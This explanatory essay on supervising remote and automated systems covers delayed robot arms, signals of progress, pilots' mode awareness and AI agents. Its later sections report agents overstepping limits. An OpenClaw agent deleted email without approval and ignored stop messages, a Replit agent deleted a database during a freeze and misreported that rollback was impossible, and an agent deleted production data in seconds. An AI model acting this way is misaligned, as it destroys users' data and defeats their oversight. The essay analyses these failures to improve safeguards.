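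A more recent test in remote surgery found smaller gains at shorter delays. *Enhancing telesurgical safety with predictive digital twin synchronization* used a computer model of the robot to compensate for the delay while people transferred pegs. The model reduced completion time by 2.2 per cent at a delay of 5 milliseconds, 6.4 per cent at 600 and 13.6 per cent at 900. People took about 242 seconds at 900 milliseconds with the model, compared with 202 seconds at 600 milliseconds without it, so shortening the delay by a third would have saved more time than the model did.

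Prediction may help most where ordinary control barely works. In *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, Verplank proposed drawing a prediction over the slow video or sonar picture from a submersible. In his simulations, this allowed good control where control would otherwise have been practically impossible.

All of these displays depend on the computer's model. The phantom is an estimate, like the dead-reckoned position on the Royal Majesty's map, and it goes wrong when something happens that the model leaves out. If the jaws jam against the table, the phantom keeps moving. The difference from the ship is that a measured picture remains on the same screen. If the delay is $d$, the useful comparison is between the video now and the prediction from one delay ago:

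$$r(t) = x_{\text{video}}(t) - x_{\text{phantom}}(t-d)$$

While the arm follows commands and the model is accurate, the difference $r$ stays close to zero, even during a movement. If the arm jams, $r$ grows. A computer could calculate $r$ and warn the operator, who would otherwise have to stop and wait one full delay to see whether the images line up.

Until the phantom and the real arm visibly differ, the operator is relying on a false position. An operator using move-and-wait has at most one move in transit when the arm jams, but one who steers a phantom continuously may have sent several seconds of further commands, all of which the arm will try to carry out. Agreement between the images confirms only what the model covers. If the gripper has dropped the peg, the real arm may still follow the phantom to the hole without it.

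An AI agent's plan, or a preview of its intended changes, serves a similar purpose to the phantom. It helps the supervisor catch a misunderstanding early, as long as the screen clearly distinguishes it from changes the agent has already made.

### Fewer commands and longer silences

According to Farajiparvar and colleagues, Sheridan and Ferrell introduced supervisory control to deal with delay by having the remote machine do more by itself. In later systems, a computer at the remote site could close the gripper or move it from one point to another without help, and operators chained these commands together for longer jobs.

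This reduces the number of waits. In the earlier example, 12 waits added about 44 seconds. With only two commands, one to fetch the peg and one to insert it, the waits would add about 7 seconds. However, the time between a command and its visible result now includes the machine's own work, which varies in length. With a hand-controlled arm, an operator who knew the delay could tell exactly when a response was overdue. After the command "insert the peg", 20 seconds without a result might mean that the computer has lost the command, that the peg is stuck or that the hole is a tight fit.

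Response times vary much more with AI agents than with remote manipulators. A request may take a second or an hour, depending on what the agent finds in the files and how quickly other services respond.

### When silence becomes evidence

How much a silence reveals depends on how long a working system usually takes. The following calculation uses invented numbers. Suppose a command has a 5 per cent chance of failing, and a failed command never produces a response. When the command works, the response times follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are the most common and long ones become steadily rarer. If the mean is $m$ seconds, the chance that a working system is still silent after $t$ seconds is $e^{-t/m}$. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the command has failed is then

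$$P(\text{failed} \mid \text{silent for } t) = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95\,e^{-t/m}}$$

With a mean response time of 10 seconds, the chance that a working system is still silent after 30 seconds is $e^{-3}$, or about 0.050. The result is

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.050} \approx 0.51$$

With a mean of 60 seconds, that chance is $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.607, and the result is

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.607} \approx 0.08$$

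After the same 30 seconds, failure is therefore about as likely as not in the first case and still improbable in the second. A supervisor often does not know which case applies. The last column of the table assumes the two means are equally likely beforehand.

| Silence so far | Chance of failure, mean 10 s | Chance of failure, mean 60 s | Chance of failure, mean unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 13% | 6% | 8% |
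| 30 seconds | 51% | 8% | 14% |
| 60 seconds | 96% | 13% | 22% |
| 3 minutes | Over 99% | 51% | 68% |

When a supervisor doesn't know the mean response time, 30 seconds of silence raises the chance that the command has failed from 5 to 14 per cent, but it raises the chance that the command is working on a slow kind of job from about 48 to 80 per cent. The silence is therefore mostly evidence that the job is slow. If the display gave the usual time for this kind of job, the supervisor could learn far more from the wait.

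When to retry also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If repeating a command that is still running would do nine times as much harm as continuing to wait for one that has failed, the supervisor should wait until the chance of failure reaches 90 per cent. This takes 51 seconds with a mean response time of 10 seconds, and a little over five minutes with a mean of 60 seconds. It makes sense to retry much sooner for a search that can safely run twice than for a payment.

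Real response times rarely follow an exponential curve exactly. On Black's delayed video link, silence was no evidence of a failed command for the first 3.5 seconds, but it was strong evidence immediately afterwards. An agent's response times may instead include a few legitimate jobs that take many times longer than the rest. Silence would then become strong evidence of failure even more slowly than in the table.

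### Received, started and completed

A system can report its progress to shorten the time an operator spends unsure whether a command has failed or is just slow. The most useful reports are that it has received the command, started acting on it and finished.

| Last signal the supervisor has seen | What it establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing yet | The command or the acknowledgement is delayed or lost |
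| Received | The command reached the system | It is waiting in a queue, the current mode is holding it back, or the system has misread it |
| Started | The system has begun to act on it | The work is slow or stuck, or another controller is opposing it |
| Completed | The system has recorded the work as finished | The result is wrong, or the record does not match the actual state |

A "received" message is useful mainly because it can arrive quickly, however long the job takes. If it takes one second on average, and the chance that the command was lost is again 5 per cent, five seconds without the message raise that chance to about 89 per cent. If the only signal were a final result that took 60 seconds on average, the same wait would raise it only to about 5.4 per cent. The message therefore lets the supervisor discover a lost command almost at once, although later failures still need their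 own signals.

Separate signals for "received" and "started" help the supervisor notice when the system has accepted a command but not acted on it. If a stop message were waiting in an agent's queue, the supervisor would see "received" without "started" and would know to stop the agent another way. A single spinning icon would look the same whether the agent was stopping, still working or stuck.

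The acknowledgement can also get lost. If a supervisor sees no "received" signal and sends the command again, the system may carry it out twice. Developers can avoid this by attaching an identifying number to each command, so that the system recognises a repeat and ignores it. The supervisor can then resend safely without knowing whether the command or the acknowledgement was lost.

During a long job, a "started" status becomes less useful as time passes. A signal that the program is still running helps little, since a program can loop forever. The time and result of the last completed step would be more useful, for example that the agent copied file 312 of 900 four seconds ago. If the count stays at 312 for several minutes, the supervisor can compare that pause with the few seconds each earlier file took, which is a far better guide than a general idea of how long agents take.

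The source of each signal also matters. The software that delivers messages to an agent can report receipt without involving the language model, and the tool that copies a file can report when it starts. "Completed" is the easiest of the three signals to get wrong. If it means only that the agent has issued its last command, it has the same fault as the lamp at Three Mile Island. To confirm that a folder has been copied, the system should count the files at the destination and compare their contents with the originals.

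## Cockpit experiments: which signals make pilots notice a mode change

A status signal is useful only if the supervisor notices it and knows what it means. Researchers have tested whether pilots do both in airliner simulators, where short labels along the top of the main flight display show which modes are active. A typical airliner has about 25 modes, according to a Boeing report quoted by AeroSafety World (2008). When a mode changes on a Boeing 747-400, a green box surrounds the new label for ten seconds.

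### Where 20 pilots looked

In a study published in 2007, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens had 20 airline pilots fly a 747-400 simulator from San Francisco to Los Angeles while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Mumaw (2000) described the set-up in *What's it doing now?*, when the team had only begun its analysis. The ten captains and ten first officers came from two US airlines and flew no other type of aircraft. An experimenter took the place of the second pilot.

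The researchers filled the hour-long flight with events that disturb the automation. For example, a late runway change deleted the take-off speeds, and air traffic control steered the aircraft off its programmed route, so the pilot had to get the automation to rejoin the route. At three points, the researchers also replaced a mode label with one that was wrong for that stage of the flight and left it there for several minutes.

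*Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020) reports that during an approach on autopilot, pilots spent about 2 per cent of their time looking at the mode labels, compared with 14 per cent on the display of the aircraft's pitch and bank and 9 per cent on its airspeed. After a mode change, they often did not look at the new label within 20 seconds.

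| Kind of mode change | Changes that pilots did not look at within 20 seconds |
|---|---|
| The pilot selected the mode | 34% |
| The mode changed by itself, as the pilot had reason to expect | 31% |
| The mode changed by itself, less expectedly | 40% |

The pilots checked their own selections no more reliably than they checked expected automatic changes. Someone who has just pressed a button probably assumes it worked, and so won't notice if the press failed to register.

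Mumaw and colleagues report a similar result from a 2006 study by Björklund and others. Six crews flew a 737 simulator from Amsterdam to London, and the pilots did not look at 40 per cent of mode changes within 20 seconds.

The Boeing report says that 30 to 40 per cent of highlighted mode changes "go undetected". This range matches the eye-tracking figures and may well come from them, but eye tracking does not measure detection. A pilot may notice a change in peripheral vision, or look directly at a label without registering it.

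### Pilots who looked and did nothing

The false labels show how large this second problem can be. Eleven pilots looked at the first label, and ten looked at each of the other two. A pilot said the mode was wrong in only one of those 31 cases.

Another part of the flight tested a real mode with a delayed effect. In VNAV PTH, one mode of the 747's vertical navigation system (VNAV), the aircraft follows the programmed path and starts its descent automatically at the planned point. In another, VNAV ALT, it stays at its present altitude. The researchers arranged for the aircraft to cruise in VNAV ALT, so the pilot had to change the mode before the descent was due.

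Four of the 20 pilots made sure VNAV PTH was active in time. Nine others looked at the VNAV ALT label but did not change the mode. The remaining seven either never looked at the label or looked at it while the eye tracker was losing data. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, add that many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend expressed surprise and did not understand why.

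One possible reason is that some pilots, according to the Boeing report, wrongly assume that all VNAV modes take their target altitudes from the programmed flight plan. A pilot who believes this can read "VNAV ALT" correctly and still expect the aircraft to descend on schedule.

A rough calculation suggests how much a more noticeable label could have helped. Suppose the four successful pilots also saw the label, so that 13 saw it and four of those acted correctly:

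$$\frac{13}{20} \times \frac{4}{13} = \frac{4}{20}$$

If a better signal had made all 20 pilots look, and the same proportion had acted, about six would have changed the mode instead of four. If the 13 recorded as looking had all understood the label and acted on it, 13 would have changed the mode. The gain from a better signal would be even smaller if some of the other seven looked while the eye tracker was losing data, as they may have.

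However, the test conditions made a more noticeable signal less useful, because the aircraft was cruising and the label stayed on the screen, so pilots had plenty of time to find it. Such a signal should help more when a mode changes suddenly and the pilot has only seconds to respond.

### A vibration on the arm

Sklar and Sarter (1999) tested flight instructors in a simulator, where unexpected mode changes were signaled by a visual cue, a vibration from a small device on the arm, or both. Participants detected more of the changes and responded faster with the vibration, whether or not they also had the visual cue. The vibration did not make them worse at the other visual tasks they were doing.

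Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* reports that pilots with a vibrating device responded to one event in about two seconds, while pilots with only visual cues took five. Pilots with the device were about one second faster for most other events. These gains would matter in a climb like the MD-88's, since an aircraft climbing at 4,000 feet per minute rises 200 feet in three seconds.

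The pilots sometimes missed the vibration when they were using the arm with the device, for example to move the aircraft's controls. This is a serious drawback, because pilots are often handling the controls when an unexpected mode change is most dangerous. Other cockpit vibrations could also mask the cue. Later work on simulated drone control confirmed that people can miss a change in a vibration, much as they can miss a change in a picture.

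Nikolic and Sarter (2001) tested peripheral visual cues instead, which Ohio State University describes as another powerful way to capture attention. A cue at the edge of the visual field leaves the hands free, and the pilot doesn't have to be looking at the right display already. Mumaw and Billman note that pilots already notice some changes this way, such as a moving airspeed scale, and usually then look at them directly.

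Designers could also move the mode labels. Pilots select modes on a panel below the windscreen, but the labels appear on a separate display, and Mumaw worried that this separation leads to poor monitoring. In a simulator experiment, 19 pilots and aerospace engineers took shorter looks at labels placed near the selection panel than at labels in the usual position. Shorter looks may mean the labels were easier to read, but they don't show that participants understood the modes better.

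None of these cues shows what the new mode will do. A vibration would probably have made more of the 747 pilots look at "VNAV ALT", but the nine who had already looked needed to know that the aircraft would not descend.

### Surprises on ordinary flights

Simulator experiments can't show which surprises trouble pilots most in service, because researchers choose the surprises. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, studied 234 reports that US airline crews filed with a safety reporting system in 2012. An unexpected mode change was the surprise itself in only ten of them. In 149, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially without the crew noticing.

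Pilots detected the problem first in 78 per cent of cases. Air traffic controllers noticed it first, or at the same moment, in 20 per cent, and they were first in 63 per cent of the cases where the aircraft had left its course. These figures may overstate how often controllers notice first, since a crew has more reason to report a deviation that a controller has already seen.

More than half of the surprises came during arrival and approach, when crews are busy and controllers often change their instructions. Trippe and Mauro traced 213 surprises to their origin, and 140 of these began with a pilot's action. In 73 of the 140, the pilot was trying to follow an air traffic control instruction. The surprise could come much later, when the aircraft reached the part of the route that the pilot had programmed wrongly. A signal at the mode change would not have revealed such an error if the mode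 was correct.

Because pilots file these reports voluntarily, nobody can calculate from them how often surprises happen. De Boer and Hurts instead surveyed Dutch airline pilots about the frequency of surprises. AeroSafety World (2010) published another survey, in which pilots at a US airline estimated, among other behaviors, how much of the time they failed to notice the automation's mode after reprogramming the flight computer or after a distraction. Pilots can only guess at this, because they cannot remember a change they never noticed.

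### What flying experience does not teach

Mauro and colleagues avoided this problem in their survey of pilots' explanations by describing the surprises themselves. Of 202 questionnaires, 178 were usable. The share of pilots who gave only acceptable explanations varied widely among the five situations.

| Surprise to explain | Pilots who gave only acceptable explanations |
|---|---|
| After a sharp turn, the aircraft overshot the radio beam leading to the runway | 83% |
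| The aircraft kept climbing after the pilot set a lower altitude | 49% |
| The aircraft did not turn when commanded just after take-off | 48% |
| The aircraft did not join the approach to a newly assigned runway | 29% |
| The aircraft missed altitude limits in a programmed descent | 21% |

The overshoot was easy to explain because a pilot flying by hand would have the same difficulty. Nothing in manual flight corresponds to the autopilot's altitude capture or its block on turns near the ground. The last two situations depend on calculations inside the flight management system that the pilots can't see.

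Experience did not predict success, even though the captains had flown an average of about 10,900 hours and the first officers about 2,400. Pilots who considered the flight management system more predictable gave better explanations. For the programmed descent, the pilots who did well also tended to rate the system as more complex, which is consistent with their knowing that it has many rules and what those rules are.

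These were the pilots' opinions of the system, however, not a separate test of their knowledge. Pilots may find the system predictable because they understand it, so the result doesn't show that persuading them it is predictable would help them.

### More noticeable signals, fewer modes or better training

Mumaw's talk suggests why experience helped so little. Pilots moving to an automated aircraft learned basic procedures, but little about why or when to use each mode. Their airlines expected them to learn the rest on the job, where they had no teacher and the system gave them too little information to work out its structure. A pilot could therefore fly for years while misunderstanding a mode, as long as the usual procedures worked.

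Boeing wanted training that gave pilots a "simple but complete" mental model by starting with a practical task, such as an early descent, and then explaining the modes behind it. It also argued that pilots could learn to use their existing aircraft better long before new cockpit designs reached airlines. As a manufacturer, Boeing has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but airlines do keep aircraft for decades.

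The evidence for training mostly shows that pilots lack knowledge, not that a course would supply it. Airlines often teach pilots to look at each new mode label and then call it out, so that both pilots know about the change, but crews in Björklund's study called out only 146 of 521 mode changes. In 114 of those call-outs, the pilot had not looked at the label first and was presumably announcing a change they had commanded or expected. Such a call-out gives the other pilot no evidence that the change happened.

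Teaching pilots where to look is also difficult, because successful pilots do not all look in the same places. Mumaw and colleagues describe a study in which the four best of 20 pilots on a manual approach spent more time looking at the display of the aircraft's pitch and bank. In a study of autopilot approaches, more time on that display was associated with worse decisions about whether to land. Adding a second pilot didn't necessarily broaden what the crew monitored, since several studies found that both pilots divided their attention among the displays in much the same way.

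Mumaw and colleagues therefore recommend teaching pilots to form expectations. They give the example of an altimeter, which pilots must adjust for the local air pressure. If a pilot enters 30.22 instead of 29.22, the aircraft is about 1,000 feet lower than the altimeter shows. Both numbers look plausible, so a pilot can't spot the mistake just by looking at the wrong one. A pilot who checked the destination's weather earlier and expects a value near 29.2 will probably catch it. The advice draws on interviews with ten very experienced pilots, so it reflects how experts say they work. The interviews could not test whether other pilots would improve by copying them.

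The best evidence here for simpler automation is that pilots in Mauro's survey explained the simplest of five situations about four times as often as the most complex. But the situations differed in other ways too, and the survey did not give pilots the same task with fewer modes. Mauro and colleagues doubt that designers could simplify much, because an airliner has to deal with complicated routes, traffic and restrictions. If a designer removes a mode that handles a complicated descent, the pilot has to do that work.

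Some complexity serves no such purpose. For example, the MD-88's autopilot did not need to cancel a level-off when someone changed the climb rate. Trippe and Mauro suggest another simplification, redesigning arrival and approach procedures so that controllers give fewer instructions that cause trouble.

More noticeable signals have the clearest experimental support, because Sklar and Sarter compared them directly with ordinary ones. But they would be hard to use for every mode change. Björklund's crews had about 43 changes per flight on a short route. If each one triggered a vibration, most vibrations would follow something the pilots had just done themselves, and the pilots would probably start to ignore them. In the vibration experiment, the researchers knew which changes would be unexpected. A real cockpit would need a rule for identifying them. For example, it could vibrate only when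 the mode changes without a pilot's command, but some of those changes are routine too.

Alerts also compete with each other, as they did on the 737 MAX. Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues (2021), in *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation*, reviewed 103 publications and found that in all three fields, existing mode displays were often too simple for what the automation could do, but adding to them risked overloading the user. Using sound or touch for the extra signals did not always solve this, since pilots tended to reject spoken messages and vibrations could become annoying.

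After studying MD-88 crews, Palmer wanted a display of the plane's predicted path. Such a display might have helped the 747 pilots more than a stronger signal or another label. Trippe and Mauro also recommend these displays, because pilots often cannot see what they have programmed. With VNAV ALT active, the display would have shown the plane flying level past the point where the descent should have begun, but the pilots would still have had to look at it.

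### Measuring what a supervisor knows

Choosing between these remedies requires knowing whether a pilot missed a change or misunderstood it. Mumaw and Billman explain that an eye tracker alone can't show this, because a pilot can look at a display without taking it in while listening to a complicated radio instruction or thinking about a holiday. People can also miss things in plain view because they don't expect them. In a 1999 experiment, people watched a video while concentrating on one part of the action, and almost half of them missed unexpected events such as a person in a gorilla suit walking through.

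Mumaw and Billman therefore suggest combining several measures. Researchers can record what pilots say to each other, or briefly hide the display and ask for the current speed or mode. They can also test whether pilots know what each mode does, as the 747 study did after the flight. Mumaw and Billman think the correct control action may be the best evidence, because a pilot who changes VNAV ALT to VNAV PTH before the descent has probably noticed and understood the problem.

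Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, criticise how researchers infer mode confusion from drivers' behaviour. Some cars have one mode that steers and controls speed while the driver must keep watching the road, and another that can take over the whole driving task. A driver who texts in the first mode may believe the second is active, or may know they should be watching the road and take the risk anyway. A clearer mode display could help with the confusion but would do little about the risk-taking.

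A driver who is wrong about which mode the car is in may still behave correctly, by luck or because the car prompts them to. Plum and Shi distinguish knowing what a car's modes do from knowing which one is active. A driver can pass a test on the first and still get the second wrong on the road. The 747 pilots who looked at VNAV ALT and did nothing may have known which mode was active but not what it did.

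### Drivers and users of AI agents

These methods transfer to other machines more easily than the signals do. A vibration on the arm helped flight instructors in a simulator, but Dönmez Özkan and colleagues cite a driving study in which steering-wheel vibrations worsened drivers' responses. A sound combined with a dashboard symbol was also not enough to communicate the mode to drivers. Designers therefore have to test a cue with the people and the task it is meant for.

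The gap between noticing a mode and understanding it is probably wider outside the cockpit. The 747 pilots were professionals who flew only one type of aircraft. Drivers are seldom trained to use their car's automation and have no co-pilot to correct them. Yet most research on drivers takes place in simulators, and Dönmez Özkan and colleagues found only one long-term study of mode awareness in everyday use, which followed Tesla drivers for six months.

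Users of AI agents usually have no training either, and they may be doing something else while the agent works. A sound could alert them that a coding agent has switched from asking permission to acting by itself. A label such as "auto" might still mean little to them, whereas "will delete files without asking" states the consequence. A developer could test the wording by pausing the agent during a real task and asking the user what the agent will do next. Recording only whether users looked at the label would miss misunderstandings like that of the nine pilots who saw "VNAV ALT" and waited for a descent that never began.

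## The OpenClaw inbox deletion: stop messages that did not stop the agent

A supervisor can notice a divergence as it happens and still be unable to stop it. This happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on her Mac mini and took instructions through a chat app on her phone.

### Three minutes of messages

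The agent had done well for weeks on what Yue called her toy inbox, a small one for testing. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, it was archiving old mail from some other accounts when she pointed it at her real inbox. She asked it to suggest which emails there to archive or delete, but added "don't action until I tell you to".

The agent began deleting instead. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, reproduced Yue's posts on his weblog and described her screenshots, which show the agent's commands in the chat. In a comment in one command, the agent announced a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. Another comment was a reminder to keep looping until everything old was gone.

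At 6:00 p.m., Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The deletion continued, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the agent's processes.

Yue then asked the agent whether it remembered being told not to act without approval. It said that it did, and that it had broken the rule and "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. It also said it had now written the rule into a file called MEMORY.md. Yue called the episode a rookie mistake and said the weeks of success had made her overconfident.

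She said her real inbox was so large that it triggered context compaction, which lost her original instruction. This could explain why the agent acted without approval, but not why it kept going after she told it to stop. The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* conflates the two failures by reporting that compaction lost her command to stop. But she sent the stop messages after the deletion had begun, and nothing in her account suggests that another compaction removed them within three minutes.

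### How compaction can lose a restriction and keep the task

A language model has no memory between steps, so before each one the software around it sends it a record that includes the standing instructions, the conversation and the results of earlier tool calls. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Every email the agent reads goes into the record and uses up part of that window.

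Suppose the window holds 150,000 words and an email takes up 500. A test inbox of 50 emails would fill a sixth of the window, and the agent could finish with the original instruction still in the record. With an inbox of several thousand, the window would be full after about 300 emails. When the record gets too long, the software has the model summarise the older part, replaces that part with the summary, and carries on.

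The summary might read, "The user wants old email cleared out of several accounts, except for anything on this keep list." This describes the job correctly but omits the instruction to wait for approval. The job is likely to stay in the summary because nearly everything in the record refers to it, including the searches, the lists of emails and the earlier archiving. The restriction may appear only once, and obeying it produces no tool results that mention it. At the next step, the model receives a clean-up task and a tool that can trash email, but no instruction to wait.

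If each compaction preserves the restriction with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that it survives $n$ of them is

$$P(\text{restriction survives}) = p^n$$

With $p = 0.95$, the restriction has a 95 per cent chance of surviving one compaction and about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten. If the toy inbox never triggered compaction, $n$ was zero, and the restriction would have survived whatever the value of $p$. In that case, weeks of success with the toy inbox gave Yue no information about the risk she was about to take.

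The commands in the screenshots fit this explanation, since the agent still had a keep list and a cut-off date, but they don't prove it. The model could have acted against the instruction while it was still in the record. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, presents compaction as what Yue "believes" happened. OpenClaw saves its sessions as files that the user can open, so the compaction summary, if there was one, could probably settle the question.

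The agent's apology cannot show whether it still had access to Yue's instruction during the deletion. The agent said "Yes, I remember," but Yue had just repeated the instruction in her question, so it could have given that answer even if the instruction had been lost.

### A stop command that had to stand alone

OpenClaw had a way to stop the agent from a phone. Its Gateway program receives the user's chat messages before the model does. @gguf/claw's *Slash Commands*, a manual for a package derived from OpenClaw, explains that if an approved sender's message contains only a command, it skips both the queue and the model. PC Gamer quotes a reply on X telling Yue that the agent would have stopped if she had just said "stop".

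She had to type the stop command exactly, though. OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows the rule that applied before the incident. The program ignored capitalization and any spaces at the start or end, then compared the whole message with six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. It also accepted "/stop". Any other message went to the model as ordinary conversation.

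| Whole message | Stopped the agent under the old rule? | Under version 2026.2.24, released after the incident? |
|---|---|---|
| stop | Yes | Yes |
| stop! | No | Yes |
| Do not do that | No | Yes |
| Stop don't do anything | No | Yes |
| STOP OPENCLAW | No | Yes |
| Stop deleting my emails | No | No |

The text box could cause the same kind of error as the cockpit display on which pilots entered both vertical speed and flight path angle. It accepted both commands and conversation, and whether "stop" was a command depended on the words around it. If Yue had pressed a wrong button, she might have seen which one. Instead, she saw her message in the chat and an agent that carried on, which is also what she would have seen if the network had been slow.

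### Waiting behind the work

How OpenClaw handled her messages next depended on its setting for messages that arrived while the agent was busy. An older manual copied in openskynet, another derivative, lists "collect" as the default for every chat app. In this mode, new messages wait until the current run ends, and the agent then receives them together. If Yue had that setting, the model would have received her stop messages only after it had finished deleting.

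In the alternative "steer" mode, messages reach the model sooner, but only after any running tool calls finish. If the agent had put its whole loop into one command, as its reminder to keep looping suggests it may have, Yue's messages would have waited until the loop finished. If it was running many short commands, the model would have received the messages between them and must have continued anyway. Nobody has published which version or setting Yue had, so readers cannot tell from the screenshots whether the model received her messages before she killed the processes.

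The exact-match rule and the queue are compatible explanations. Because of the rule, OpenClaw treated a stop command as an ordinary message, which the queue may then have delayed. A recognised command would have bypassed the queue.

The reply on X also advised saying "stop" several times if several tasks were queued. An early change to the documentation, made when the project was called Clawdbot, may explain this advice. According to the manual, "/stop" ended the current run before the change, also cleared that session's queued messages after it, and by February 2026 stopped any sub-agents as well. Queued tasks cannot be the main reason Yue failed to stop the agent, because the program had not recognised even one stop command. They could still matter to someone whose agent is working in two sessions, since "/stop" applies only to the active chat.

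Killing the processes at the Mac mini worked whichever of these explanations is right, because it did not depend on the wording of the stop messages, the queue or the model.

### OpenClaw's repairs

OpenClaw (2026) released version 2026.2.24 on 25 February, two days after Yue's post. The update added her three phrases to the list and allowed punctuation at the end (the release notes give "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" as an example). According to the notes, the program still matches only whole messages. This is sensible because a user who writes "stop archiving the newsletters" probably wants the rest of the job to continue.

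But the new list covers the words that one frightened person used. The next person may write "Stop deleting my emails", which doesn't match the longer list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* either. That page adds "halt" and stop words in several other languages, and drops "wait". It also says that stopping a background process takes a separate kill command, which the user should ask the agent to run. A user whose agent hasn't responded to stop messages would then depend on the model again to run that command.

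Ordinary messages now reach a busy agent sooner. OpenClaw's *Command queue* lists "steer" as the default, but warns that steering does not abort a tool that is already running. A recognised stop cancels waiting messages before it ends the active run, so that they don't start another job. Users can also choose "interrupt", which makes any new message abort the run. With that setting, Yue's question at 6:00 would have ended the run, but an idle remark would also end a job the user wanted finished.

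Other agent software has had worse problems with stopping. According to PraisonAI's *Bot Run Control*, releases of one framework before a June 2026 fix connected the interrupt to the wrong part of the program, so "/stop" silently did nothing. A user could have typed the command correctly and seen the same result as Yue.

### What the record supports

No independent investigation of the incident has been published. CoClaw, a site that reviewed the coverage, found no session logs, full transcript or developers' account of what went wrong. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page lists one report and attributes its description of the events to Yue. PC Gamer raised the possibility that none of it was real, because it seemed odd that she never tried the single word "stop".

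The old code makes her story more believable because all three messages would have failed in the way she described, and someone inventing the incident would have needed to know the rule or be lucky. The code cannot show that the deletion took place or what caused it.

The extent of the damage is also uncertain. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* says that more than 200 emails were "irreversibly deleted", but the agent said it had trashed and archived them, and the word "trash" also appears in the screenshots. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, and archived messages stay in the account. Unless something emptied the trash, Yue could probably have recovered most of the emails, though she would still have had to sort hundreds of them back into place.

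### Replit: a freeze that was only text

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live production database. Jason Lemkin, the founder using the agent, had declared a freeze on code and actions and had repeatedly told it not to change anything. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* recounts that the agent then reported that it had deleted the database "without permission during an active code and action freeze".

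Lemkin learned of the deletion only after it was complete, so he had no chance to send a stop message. There is also no sign that compaction had removed the freeze. The agent mentioned the freeze in its own report, although this is weak evidence for the same reason as the apology in Yue's case. Evidently, keeping an instruction in the record is not always enough to make the agent follow it. Lemkin believed he had locked the database, but according to the paper, a prohibition typed into a prompt is only a request, which the agent weighs against others and can override.

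Lemkin wrote on X that the agent had told him it was impossible to roll the database back to an earlier version. He later reported that the rollback had worked. If he had accepted the agent's account, he might have given up recoverable data. The agent had presented a guess about the database service as if it had checked. A supervisor should look at the service's own list of backups, or try the restore on a copy, before deciding that the data is gone.

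### Nine seconds

In the PocketOS case, described in the same paper, a coding agent running in the Cursor editor was doing a routine task on a test system. In about nine seconds, it used an access token to delete the company's production database and all the backups stored with it.

Suppose a supervisor is already watching the screen and the agent posts a 20-word description of the command as it starts. At four words a second, reading it takes five seconds. Deciding that it is wrong might take three, and typing "stop" and sending it another two:

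$$5 + 3 + 2 = 10 \text{ seconds} > 9 \text{ seconds}$$

These assumptions are generous, since a real command is harder to read than a sentence, and the stop message still has to arrive and take effect. A supervisor who glances at a phone once a minute will take half a minute, on average, to see the message. Better stop phrases would not have helped PocketOS.

Yue had more time. About two minutes passed between "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept working through the inbox. A stop that worked at 6:01 would have come too late for the emails already in the trash but could have protected the rest. Her first message asked what was going on. With a working stop control, she could have halted the agent before trying to diagnose the problem.

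When damage takes only seconds, the software has to pause before the action. If it holds a deletion until someone approves it, the supervisor can take as long as necessary to read the request.

### Which fix addresses which cause

| Fix | Agent acts without approval | Stop message fails | Deletion takes seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction enforced by code | Prevents it | Makes stopping less urgent | Prevents it |
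| Stop control that bypasses the model | No effect | Repairs it | Usually too late |
| Visible list of active restrictions | Can expose the risk beforehand | No effect | Helps only if the user looks first |
| Reversible deletion | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage if the copy survives |

Tom's Hardware notes that the contents of MEMORY.md effectively survive compaction, so storing the restriction there, outside the conversation, would address the cause Yue suspected. But the model could still fail to follow the rule, as Lemkin's agent did with its written instructions. A larger context window, which some commenters suggested, would only postpone the compaction.

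A permission works differently, because the software refuses the action whatever the model remembers or decides. For Yue's task, the agent could have had permission to read email but not to move or trash it. The manual for @gguf/claw also lists a setting that requires approval for every command the agent runs on the computer. This would probably have stopped the first deletion, but it would also have required approval for every harmless search, and a user who has approved 50 searches may approve the deletion without reading it. Requiring approval only for commands that change something makes more sense.

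An agent's permissions can be broader than anyone realizes. PocketOS's token was meant for managing web domains, and nobody had noticed that it could also delete production data. A developer therefore has to test what the agent can do with its access, preferably by trying a forbidden action on a copy of the data.

OpenClaw already had a stop control that bypassed the model, but it didn't work for Yue because she had to know the right words. A button avoids this problem, and OpenClaw's web interface had one, but she was using a chat app on her phone. A better chat version could halt the agent on any message that begins with "stop" and then ask whether the user meant to end the whole job. Wrongly pausing a newsletter clean-up wastes a few seconds, which is much less harmful than wrongly continuing a deletion. The system also needs to acknowledge the stop, as with the delayed robot arm, so the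 user knows at once whether to run to the computer.

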